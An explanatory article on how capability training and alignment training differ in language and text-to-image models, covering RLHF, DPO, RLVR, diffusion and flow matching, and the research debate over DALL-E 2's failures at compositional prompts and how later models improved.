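# Capability Training and Alignment Training in Image and Language Models

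## What are capability training and alignment training?

Capability training extends what an artificial intelligence model can do. Alignment training changes which of its possible outputs the model gives, to fit what its users or developers want. Researchers use both terms for generative models, which produce text, images or other media in response to a written request called a prompt. Teaching a language model a programming language that its earlier training did not cover is capability training. Training the same model to answer politely, or to refuse to help with a crime, is alignment training.

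Many cases are harder to classify. Suppose an image model draws a requested scene correctly one time in fifty and, after further training, nine times in ten. The training may have given it a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. A usable definition of capability therefore has to specify how many attempts, what prompting, and how much computation the model gets to produce a result. Alignment is how closely the model's behavior matches what people want from it.

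### How developers train a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. It generates a passage by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts tokens in text from the web, books, code and documents. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they use.

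Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model by Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and what look like fragments of an online almanac. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both outputs contain the fact, but the later training changed the form of the answer.

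All training after pretraining is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model to predict the next token on those pairs. A modest number of examples is enough to turn a model that completes text into one that responds to questions. Lambert writes that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, used about 10,000.

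For many requests people can recognise the better of two answers more easily than they can specify what makes it better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. For a prompt x and two answers a and b, the predicted chance that raters prefer a is

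P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The language model then generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

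The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. A larger β keeps the two closer together. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training that raises the score without limit tends to produce answers that read badly despite their high scores.

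Raschka notes in *What does it mean to align an LLM* that the InstructGPT paper's stated aim was to align models with their users' intent. In practice, the paper measured instruction following, truthfulness and toxicity, which Raschka points out do not cover everything that human values might mean.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Its inventors worked out what the best solution to the RLHF objective looks like and turned that into a loss on the preference pairs themselves. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, the loss for a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b is

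−log σ( β log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] ).

The loss falls as the probability of a relative to b rises from its value under the reference model. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance and costs far less to run.

Developers do not need human judgements when a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward for a mathematics problem comes from comparing the final answer with the known one, and the reward for code comes from running tests. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name in their work on Tülu 3 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with its R1 model in 2025. According to The RLHF Book, the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model.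 Developers have since raised that share considerably.

### The parts of a text-to-image model

Image models also go through pretraining and post-training, but they learn from pictures with captions. Captions people write for the web tend to name the main subject and leave out the background and layout. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) therefore used a model that takes both images and text to write half their captions in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper on Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.

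A text encoder turns the caption or prompt into lists of numbers that the image network can use. Developers normally use an existing encoder and leave its parameters fixed. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. According to *Generative Models* (2026), CLIP captures overall concepts and style well but struggles with complex spatial layouts and lettering. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5, a language model from Google, to capture detail. Qwen-Image-2.0, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, goes further and uses a complete vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, as its encoder (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

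The next part is an autoencoder, a pair of networks. One compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other expands the latent back into pixels. The generator works on latents because processing them takes much less computation than processing pixels.

The generator itself turns noise into a picture. During training the program takes the latent of a real picture, x, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

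z = (1 − t)x + tε.

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives z, t and the encoded caption, and predicts ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 0. This method is flow matching with straight paths, also called rectified flow. Many older diffusion models follow curved paths and predict the noise itself, but they also produce an image by removing noise step by step.

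### One prompt, from text to picture

Esser and colleagues illustrate several sample prompts, including "A crab made of cheese on a plate". Stable Diffusion 3 generates a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture from this prompt as follows.

Two CLIP encoders and T5 convert the prompt into a sequence of 154 vectors with 4,096 numbers each, 77 from the CLIP pair and 77 from T5. The CLIP encoders also produce a single vector of 2,048 numbers that coarsely summarizes the whole prompt. The latent is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, 8 times smaller than the picture on each side. Each cell has 16 numbers, so the latent has 262,144 numbers, compared with over three million for the pixels. The program fills this grid with random noise and cuts it into 4,096 patches of two cells by two.

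A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, then passes information among all the patches and the 154 text vectors. At this stage the network must attach "cheese" to the crab and not to the plate, which researchers call attribute binding. The network outputs a direction for every patch, the program takes a step, and the cycle repeats, up to 50 times in the runs Esser and colleagues tested. The early steps, when the grid is still mostly noise, determine the layout, and the later ones fill in texture. Finally, the autoencoder expands the latent into pixels.

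A different random start gives a different crab. It may also give an ordinary crab next to a piece of cheese, so a single picture is weak evidence about what the model can draw.

### Classifier-free guidance

In practice the program usually exaggerates the influence of the prompt. The method is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced and which most diffusion models now use. During training the program blanks out the caption at random, so that one network learns to predict both with a caption and without. Blanking 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well in their tests, and 50% worked worse. When generating, the network runs twice at every step, and the program combines the two predictions:

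guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with prompt) − w × (prediction without prompt).

When w = 0, the second term is zero and the prompt has its ordinary influence. As w grows, each step moves further in the direction that distinguishes pictures of a cheese crab from pictures in general.

Stronger guidance makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans measured this on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, generated from class labels such as a dog breed. The Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, rose from 53.7 without guidance to 260.2 at w = 4. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the whole set of generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at w = 0.1 and then worsened to 26.22 at w = 4. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so much of what a model appears able to do depends on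 a setting that anyone can change when using it.

Guidance can also affect training. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, tried reinforcement learning on Qwen-Image-2.0 with guidance switched off throughout. The reward scores rose steadily, but the model lost the ability to reproduce particular styles and the faces of celebrities. They attribute this to the base model needing guidance to make full use of what it learned in pretraining. In their final method, they used guidance to generate the pictures for scoring but left it out of the training objective.

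### Two meanings of "alignment" in image papers

In work on image models, "alignment" can mean how well the picture matches the prompt, which papers often call "text-image alignment". The word can also mean fit with human preferences, as it does for language models. For images, those preferences include beauty, realism and anything else that makes people choose one picture over another. *ArtAug* (2024) uses "alignment training" in this wider sense, for improving image quality by matching what people like.

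Xu and colleagues keep the two apart by building separate reward models. Their "image-text alignment" reward checks first for the right objects in the right number, then for colours, sizes and materials, then for spatial relations, and last for actions and poses. It does not measure beauty, so an ugly but accurate image should score well. An aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting and texture. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a similar pair of rewards.

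Human ratings show that the two qualities can change separately. Esser and colleagues asked raters which picture followed the prompt more faithfully and which looked better. When they removed the T5 encoder from Stable Diffusion 3, the reduced version won 50% of comparisons against the full model on looks, 46% on following the prompt, and 38% on spelling out requested text.

They also overlap, because people tend to prefer a picture that shows what they asked for. In an example from *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025), two androids hold hands in the picture that raters preferred and only stand together in the other. A few chosen pairs can show that fidelity affects preference, but not how much. Some studies combine both in a single judgement. The instructions in *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) tell raters to weigh prompt alignment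 and aesthetic quality together and give one ranking, so it is impossible to tell from the ranking which of the two decided it.

The two kinds of training also share methods. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) used preference training, with human ratings, a reward model and fine-tuning, to make images match prompts such as "two green dogs in a city" more closely. Better "alignment" in a paper may therefore mean more accurate pictures, more attractive ones, or both.

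### Three ways to divide the training

Writers usually separate capability training from alignment training by stage, by training signal or by effect. Dividing by stage assigns pretraining to capability and everything afterwards to alignment. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) does this, and lists even reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) under "alignment training". Dividing by signal depends on the source of the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns human preferences to alignment and verifiable rewards to capability, and *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) makes much the same division, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls RLVR "objective alignment". Dividing by effect depends on what the model could do before training. Training is capability creation if it lets the model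 produce outputs it could not practically produce before, and elicitation if it makes the model reliably show an ability it already had. The Qwen team sorts its image model's failures similarly. It adds pretraining data when knowledge is missing, uses reinforcement learning for alignment problems, and rewrites the prompt when the model already has the ability but the wording was at fault.

The same training can be classified differently by stage, signal and effect. When a language model improves at competition mathematics through RLVR, the training is alignment training by stage but capability training by signal. Its classification by effect depends on whether the base model already solved the same problems in some of its attempts. When developers train an image model with a fidelity reward learned from human scores until it draws the cheese crab correctly almost every time, the training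 is alignment training by both stage and signal. By effect, it is elicitation if the earlier model drew the crab correctly once in fifty tries, and capability creation if that model would have failed in thousands of tries.

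## What did the early failures of text-to-image models show?

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model. It drew convincing pictures in many styles, including scenes nobody could have photographed, such as an astronaut on a horse. Within about a week, researchers were giving it prompts they expected it to get wrong. Their results started a long argument over whether the model lacked an ability or had one that its design made unreliable.

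### Fourteen hard prompts

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote 14 prompts to test for weaknesses they suspected and generated ten images from each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten.

One prompt asked for a red basketball with flowers on it, in front of a blue one with a similar pattern. The model had to give each ball the right colour, put the red one in front, and connect "similar" to the flowers. One image met every condition, and most of the others left something out.

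Another prompt asked for a couple in formal evening wear, caught in a downpour with no umbrellas. Six of the first ten images clearly matched the prompt. The images looked like photographs, and OpenAI did not let users publish photographic images of people who might be recognisable, so the researchers asked for an oil painting instead. Five of those ten images were right, and the other five included an umbrella. A third run, with almost the same wording, gave two correct images out of ten. Ten images are evidently too few to give more than a rough success rate. The umbrellas suggest that naming an object made it likely to appear, even after "no".

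The third prompt described a donkey playing tug-of-war against an octopus, with the rope in the donkey's mouth and a cat jumping over it. A content filter rejected the prompt, probably because it contained the letters "war", so DALL-E 2 produced no images. The researchers reworded it as a "game" in which each animal holds one end of a rope. All ten resulting images contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed an octopus with eight legs, and none got more than one of the stated relations right.

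The bad pictures are evidence of what the model could draw, but the rejection is not, because the filter applied OpenAI's policy to the text of the prompt. Counting the rejection as a failed drawing would confuse a restriction on use with a limit on ability. OpenAI later announced that it was making the filters more accurate, so that they would block prompts that broke its rules and still allow creative ones.

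Marcus and colleagues also reported what the model did well. When a prompt named two or three objects, the model almost always drew them all. A property in the prompt usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. The model followed instructions about style and viewpoint well, but had trouble with relations between objects, and apparently with numbers and negation. The researchers added that the right standard depends on the use. An artist who picks from ten candidates can judge the system by its best image, but a safety-critical application needs far more consistency.

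### Simple relations between familiar things

Several of those 14 prompts were long, so the model might have failed because they contained too much detail. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, used prompts as short as "a box on a knife". They chose 15 relations that psychologists and linguists regard as basic. Eight were physical, such as *in*, *on* and *under*, and seven involved an agent, such as *pushing* and *helping*. For each relation, they drew five pairs at random from a list of 12 objects and agents, which gave 75 prompts. They kept the first 18 images for each prompt, 1,350 in all. When the filter rejected a prompt such as "a man kicking a man", they replaced the second figure until the filter accepted the prompt.

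Participants recruited online saw the 18 images for a prompt in a grid and selected every image that matched. The analysis covers 169 people, who rated ten prompts each. On average they selected 22.2% of the images (28.4% for relations with an agent and 16.9% for physical ones). The share selected was significantly above zero for all 15 relations, but significantly above 25% for only three (*touching*, *helping* and *kicking*), and above 50% for none. Conwell and Ullman suspect that raters were generous with *helping*, since a picture of one robot touching another could be interpreted as helping.

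*Touching* had the highest average, 42%, but participants accepted 87% of the images for a child touching a bowl and only 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suggest that the training pictures explain the gap. If pictures with a child and a bowl usually show the child touching the bowl, a model can produce the right image without using the word "touching". In another of their examples, which the raters did not judge, DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman argue that a model that had learned what "in" and "on" mean should be able to apply them to any two objects.

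Both contrasts change more than one thing. The second animal prompt replaces both the child and the bowl, and the cup prompt changes the preposition as well as the order and describes something that is hard to balance. They are good evidence that success depended on which things the prompt named, but weaker evidence that the relation word had no effect. Comparing images for "a child touching a bowl" with images for "a child and a bowl" would test that. Outside researchers could not check the training-data explanation directly because OpenAI had not released the training set. An average of 11% could come from two good pictures among 18, or from 18 doubtful pictures that a few people accepted.

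*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) extended the tests to eight features of grammar, including passives, word order, comparatives and negation. The researchers report that young children master all eight, but that DALL-E 2 could not reliably produce images that matched the syntax of the prompts.

### Words that did two jobs

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that DALL-E 2 often drew two meanings of a single word, whereas people normally settle on one. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of 12 images showed both the animal and a baseball bat. Across 17 prompts of this kind, about 80% of the images showed both meanings. Rassin and colleagues constructed the prompts to bring out the effect, so the 80% figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. More explicit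 wording usually prevented it. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

Using control prompts, they also found that properties spread from one object to another. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all 12 images, while "a fish and an ingot" gave none. Across six such pairs of prompts, the property appeared on the wrong object in 97.2% of the test images and 15.2% of the controls. Nouns had the same effect. "A zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 images, while "a zebra and a gravel street" never did. Across ten such pairs, the effect appeared in 92.5% of the test images and 6.6% of the controls.

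The controls show that the words did influence the pictures. The word "gold" affected the image, but the information about which object it described was lost. Rassin and colleagues did not determine whether the text encoder or the image generator caused this. In brief trials, the much smaller DALL-E mini did not draw double meanings, and Stable Diffusion did so less often. The researchers suspect that these models only looked better because they followed prompts less closely. If so, a more capable model can make an error that a weaker one avoids only because it follows the prompt less closely.

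### What CLIP recorded about a scene

OpenAI's researchers had already described the problem and suggested a cause in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced DALL-E 2. The model works in two stages. A network called the prior turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises a picture's content. A diffusion model, the decoder, then turns the embedding into an image. If the embedding does not record which cube is red, the decoder may make the wrong one red.

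CLIP's training does little to make it record how the objects in an image are arranged. It shows CLIP many images and captions together and rewards it for rating each image as more similar to its own caption than to the others. CLIP can pick out the caption for a red cube on a blue cube from captions about dogs and beaches just by detecting "red", "blue" and "cube". As the pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, the training rarely shows CLIP two images that contain the same objects in different arrangements, and only such pairs would force it to learn the difference.

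An extreme case shows what would be lost. Suppose the embedding were just the sum of one vector for each important word:

v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(cube).

The sum would be the same whichever cube was on top. Researchers call this kind of representation a bag of words because it keeps the words but discards their order.

Ramesh and colleagues supported their explanation with two sets of images. For the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 matched colours to cubes less reliably than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that did not use CLIP embeddings in this way. They also encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them from the embeddings. In two examples the objects swapped colours, and in a third the decoder did not reliably reproduce their relative sizes. This second test is especially informative because it started from pictures, so the errors did not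 come from misreading a sentence. These are a few chosen examples and do not give an error rate.

The CLIP stage made DALL-E 2's images more diverse. In head-to-head comparisons with GLIDE, raters preferred DALL-E 2 for diversity 70.5% of the time, but for matching the caption only 45.3% of the time. The CLIP embedding does not fully explain why DALL-E 2 attached properties to the wrong objects, because the decoder also received the caption directly. Ramesh and colleagues hoped the words would supply the missing links, but found that this "offers little help". Training did not teach the decoder to make good use of the caption.

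Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of two simple objects. CLIP chose between two descriptions of each scene. It identified which shape was present 91% of the time and which colour 94% of the time. When it had to match colours to shapes, such as by choosing between "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere" for a scene with a yellow sphere and a gray cube, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

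Clark and Jaini gave the same questions to two image generators. They added noise to a scene, had the generator remove it under each description in turn, and counted the description that produced the smaller error as the answer. Imagen, a Google model that reads prompts with the T5 language model, scored 100% when each description gave the colour and shape of both objects. Stable Diffusion scored 85%, even though it uses CLIP's own text encoder. Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each word, while CLIP compares one summary vector for the text with one for the image. This suggests that the text encoder preserves more about which words belong together than CLIP's matching score shows. Imagen and Stable Diffusion also differ in size and training data, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to the text encoder alone. Imagen was still close to chance when a description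 gave the position of only one object.

Later work changed the explanation further. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed that when the wrong caption swapped the objects' properties, CLIP matched images with captions at close to chance, 50% to 56%. They then trained linear classifiers on the embeddings to answer questions such as what colour the cube is. On combinations left out of the classifiers' training, accuracy was 95% or higher from image embeddings and 99% or higher from text embeddings. Both kinds of embedding therefore contained the links between properties and objects, but encoded them in ways that did not match. A linear adjustment to the text embeddings improved the matching without retraining CLIP.

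More complex captions were harder to recover. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tried to reconstruct whole captions from a single text vector. CLIP's vector did poorly on relations, links between properties and objects, counts and negation, and some other encoders did significantly better. The two findings are compatible, because identifying one colour in a scene with two objects requires much less information than reconstructing a sentence. They only partly explain the swapped colours in DALL-E 2's reconstructions, because if a linear classifier can recover each object's colour from an image embedding, a decoder trained on such embeddings might have learned to do so too.

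### Did the model understand its prompts?

Conwell and Ullman concluded that systems like DALL-E 2 "do not yet have relational compositionality", which means the use of rules to build the meaning of a description from its parts. They inferred that even DALL-E 2's correct pictures probably came from familiarity with similar images, and that the system differed in kind from human understanding.

Marcus made a related argument in *Horse rides astronaut*, a May 2022 essay about Imagen. The model could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, it failed in all four attempts that Marcus had seen. Defenders of the model offered excuses, including that the training set was wrong for the task and that the model had enough common sense to reject the request. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, obtained the picture by rewording the prompt.

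Because Imagen could draw the scene, Marcus concluded that it had failed to understand the plain request. He thought the failure also cast doubt on the successful picture of an astronaut riding a horse, which might come from something closer to matching keywords than to working out who rides whom. He answered "a definite maybe" to whether a skilled user can get a given picture out of the system, and "almost certainly 'no'" to whether the system has a deep understanding of language.

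The first of these questions is whether a model can produce the intended picture when the user is free to try many prompts. Neyshabur's prompt showed that Imagen could produce the horse picture with the right wording. But Marcus and colleagues cite a user who spent considerable time rewording prompts for DALL-E 2 and in several cases never got the intended picture.

The second question is harder to settle with pictures. If understanding a relation means being able to apply it to any pair of objects, the failure with the monkey and the iguana shows that DALL-E 2 did not understand "touching". If understanding comes in degrees, the same results show a weak and uneven grasp. Agreement was above zero for all 15 relations, although chance and familiar pairings could account for some of it. Success after rewording a prompt does not settle the question either. The model may have represented who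 was to ride whom, but too weakly to outweigh the many training pictures of people on horses, and the new wording may have strengthened that representation. The tests therefore support the claim that these models did not follow relations reliably, but do not establish that they had learned nothing about relations.

Changing the text encoding directly gives firmer evidence of where the fault lies. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) changes only the vectors that Stable Diffusion's image network receives for the prompt. For a prompt with a red car and a yellow cat, it moves the vector for "car" towards "red" and away from "yellow", and does the reverse for "cat". On a set of prompts with two coloured objects, human evaluators' score for correct attributes rose from 59.1 to 74.0. The model had no further training, so its image network could already draw many of the combinations it had been getting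 wrong.

This would not surprise Marcus, who also placed the fault in the connection between words and images. His critics disagreed with him mainly about what it would take to fix it. Gwern blamed specific choices in DALL-E 2. It had to fit any number of details into a vector of fixed size, and CLIP's text encoder was small and had learned only from short image captions. He thought the decoder could draw complex scenes, but CLIP gave it the wrong information about what to draw. He expected that connecting the image generator to a large existing language model would fix much of the problem without a new kind of architecture.

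Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI later partly blamed the captions in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper on DALL-E 3. They wrote that web captions often omit the layout and the number, colour and size of objects. A model that seldom sees such words with matching pictures has little chance to learn what they mean. The researchers trained otherwise identical image models on the same pictures with different captions, and found that detailed machine-written captions made the generated images match their descriptions better. But they measured the match with CLIP similarity, which barely changes when two objects swap colours, so the experiment supports better captions in general but is poor evidence about attribute binding.

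The same paper returns to one of the 14 prompts from 2022, which asked for someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. None of DALL-E 2's ten images had shown a coin that large. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI first had the language model GPT-4 expand the prompt into a paragraph that describes a person holding "a gigantic quarter the size of a pizza", and the paper shows the best of four images. The image model therefore received a prompt in which GPT-4 had already spelled out the joke. Whether that counts as understanding depends on whether one judges the image model alone or the whole system.

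Marcus saw no principled difference between Imagen and DALL-E 2 and expected the same faults in both, because both treated a phrase as a string of words, with no step for working out its grammatical structure. He thought nobody yet knew how to build the kind of system required. Conwell and Ullman proposed borrowing components from robotics that track where things are, and using layers that multiply signals together. Gwern predicted that known methods would be enough. Unusual arrangements are the best test of these positions. Gwern's diagnosis gains support if models that still read prompts as strings learn to draw a cup on a spoon as readily as a spoon in a cup, while Marcus's gains support if they improve only on familiar scenes. Marcus held to his view in *Image generation* in 2025, after Google's Imagen 4 failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut in four attempts.

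Later experiments with small models support the explanation from training data. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is approximately a sum of one vector for each object. But CLIP has no simple rule for building an object's vector from its properties, and seems to learn each combination separately. In the same paper, small models trained from scratch on artificial scenes could recognise objects with new combinations of properties only when the training data covered enough combinations. The successful models were ordinary transformers that learned from the data to combine properties through multiplication-like interactions, the kind of operation that Conwell and Ullman had wanted designers to build in. However, the scenes were much simpler than the ones people describe in prompts.

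## What made those failures rarer, and which remain?

OpenAI replaced DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3 in 2023. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested DALL-E 3 on the 75 short relation prompts that Conwell and Ullman had given DALL-E 2. Online participants again selected the images that matched each prompt. Average agreement rose for every relation, and for *on*, *near* and *in* it rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

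OpenAI's software often has GPT-4 rewrite a prompt before DALL-E 3 receives it. Fu and colleagues told GPT-4 to leave the wording alone and retried until the final prompt matched the original, so the gain came from the image model and its text encoder, not from GPT-4's rewriting. They could not repeat the earlier test exactly, because OpenAI's policies blocked some prompts about kicking or hitting and they had to reword 25 of the 75. But the sample size in their statistical comparison matches the 50 prompts they left unchanged, so these changes probably do not explain the gain.

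They then swapped the two things in 30 of the prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly overall. It hardly changed for *near* and *touching*, which mean the same in either order, but fell sharply for *on*, *in* and *chasing*. A third set of 60 prompts joined two relations, as in "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", and agreement was low for most combinations.

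These results don't fully support either side of the 2022 argument. Conwell and Ullman had paired their objects at random, so many of their prompts were odd, but DALL-E 3 still improved on the earlier results. However, it did worse when a familiar arrangement was reversed. Fu and colleagues suspected that reversed scenes were rarer in the training data, and used the language model GPT-3 to estimate how probable each prompt was as text. More probable prompts gave better images, but the correlation was only 0.09, which leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained.

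The study cannot show which of OpenAI's changes made those failures rarer. Finding out would require changing one part of a model and keeping the rest the same.

### Larger models

Parti, a Google model from 2022, gives direct evidence that larger models make better images. It represents a picture as 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possible codes, and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts text. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Image quality and the match with the prompt improved consistently as the model grew. The largest version was the best at complex compositions and at scenes that require knowledge of the world.

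This supports Gwern's prediction that known methods would achieve a lot, but it does not show which part of the network had to grow. From the smallest version to the largest, the text encoder went from 12 layers to 16, the part that produces the image went from 12 to 64, and the layers in both became four times as wide. A larger network also does more computation on every training picture.

We could learn even less about the effect of size by comparing Parti with DALL-E 2, because the two models also differed in design and training data. Betker and colleagues point out that Google had used machine-written captions to train Parti.

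### Better text encoders

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) tested the effects of separately enlarging the text encoder and the image network in Imagen, Google's other model of that year. The image network was a U-Net, the design that most diffusion models used at the time. A larger U-Net improved the pictures, but a larger text encoder improved both their realism and their match to the prompt significantly more. The best results came from T5-XXL, an encoder with 4.6 billion parameters.

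The team also found that giving the image network a separate vector for each text token worked much better than averaging the vectors into one. This supports Gwern's view that DALL-E 2's failures came partly from compressing a whole description into a single vector.

Scale and data are hard to separate here too. T5 learned from ordinary text, so an image model that uses it gains knowledge of language that was not in the image model's training captions. Replacing CLIP with T5 changes the encoder's size, training data and training task at once. Comparing larger and smaller versions of T5 is a cleaner test of the effect of size.

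How much the encoder matters depends on the image network. Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, followed prompts almost as well without T5. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) investigated why by encoding each word without its context, so that the image network had to work out how the words fitted together. Two older U-Net models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1, failed completely, while newer transformer models still worked. In a more controlled comparison, a transformer and a U-Net used the same T5 encoder on artificial prompts. Removing the context made the results no worse in 67.56% of cases for the transformer, compared with 26.27% for the U-Net.

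Marcus objected in 2022 that these systems had no step for working out the grammar of a phrase. In the newer models, the image network works out some of the grammar, although nobody designed a separate step for it.

### More detailed captions

The captions experiment behind DALL-E 3 is the best test of the effect of data, because it trained three models of the same size on the same pictures with different captions. The first model's captions came from the web. For the second, 95% were short machine-written captions that named the main subject. For the third, 95% were long machine-written captions that also described the background, colours, style and any lettering. For a picture of a quilt on an ironing board, the web caption was "is he finished...just about!", while the long one described the patchwork, the pastel strips and the iron resting on them.

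Both kinds of machine-written caption improved CLIP similarity, a measure that is poor at detecting swapped properties. The improvement was slight when the test prompts were captions written by people, and much larger when they were long and machine-written. Much of the benefit therefore appeared only with prompts that resembled the new training data, and ordinary users do not write such prompts.

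Betker and colleagues attributed some of DALL-E 3's remaining failures to errors in the captions it was trained on. The model was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind", which they attributed to their captioning model's unreliable descriptions of position. They gave the same explanation for DALL-E 3's trouble with particular species of plants and birds, but did not test either explanation separately. The typical failures they illustrate include an image for a prompt that asked for a horse riding an astronaut.

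DALL-E 3 was a larger version of the experimental models, with several other improvements. It scored 81.1% for matching colours to objects on T2I-CompBench, an automated test, compared with 59.2% for DALL-E 2. Betker and colleagues warn against crediting such gains to captions alone, since they lacked the time and computing power to test each change separately. Gains in later commercial models are also hard to attribute to a single change, because their makers tend to change size, data and design together.

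### Language models that rewrite prompts

Because DALL-E 3 had learned from long captions, OpenAI had GPT-4 turn users' short prompts into long ones. Betker and colleagues measured the effect on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts that came out with Imagen. A version of GPT-4 that could process images compared each picture with the original prompt. Rewriting raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%. DALL-E 2 went only from 49.0% to 52.4%, and SDXL from 46.9% to 51.1%. The long prompts were evidently of most use to a model that had trained on long captions. (The judge did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, counting among them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

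When rewriting succeeds, the image model could already draw the scene and had lacked only a full or clear enough description of it.

### What GenEval measured

Researchers needed a way to compare many models without having people look at every image. The most widely used test of this kind has been *GenEval* (2023), by Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt. It has 553 prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions, and colours matched to two objects.

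An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, first detects the objects named in the prompt. For a counting prompt, the program compares the number of detected objects with the number requested. For colour, it cuts out the object, masks the background and uses CLIP to classify the colour. For position, it uses the boxes around two objects to calculate whether, for instance, one is to the left of the other. The image passes only if it meets the conditions of its prompt.

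*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best score on GenEval was 0.61 when it appeared, and that recent models score about 0.90. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 from a system that repeatedly checks and revises its images without further training.

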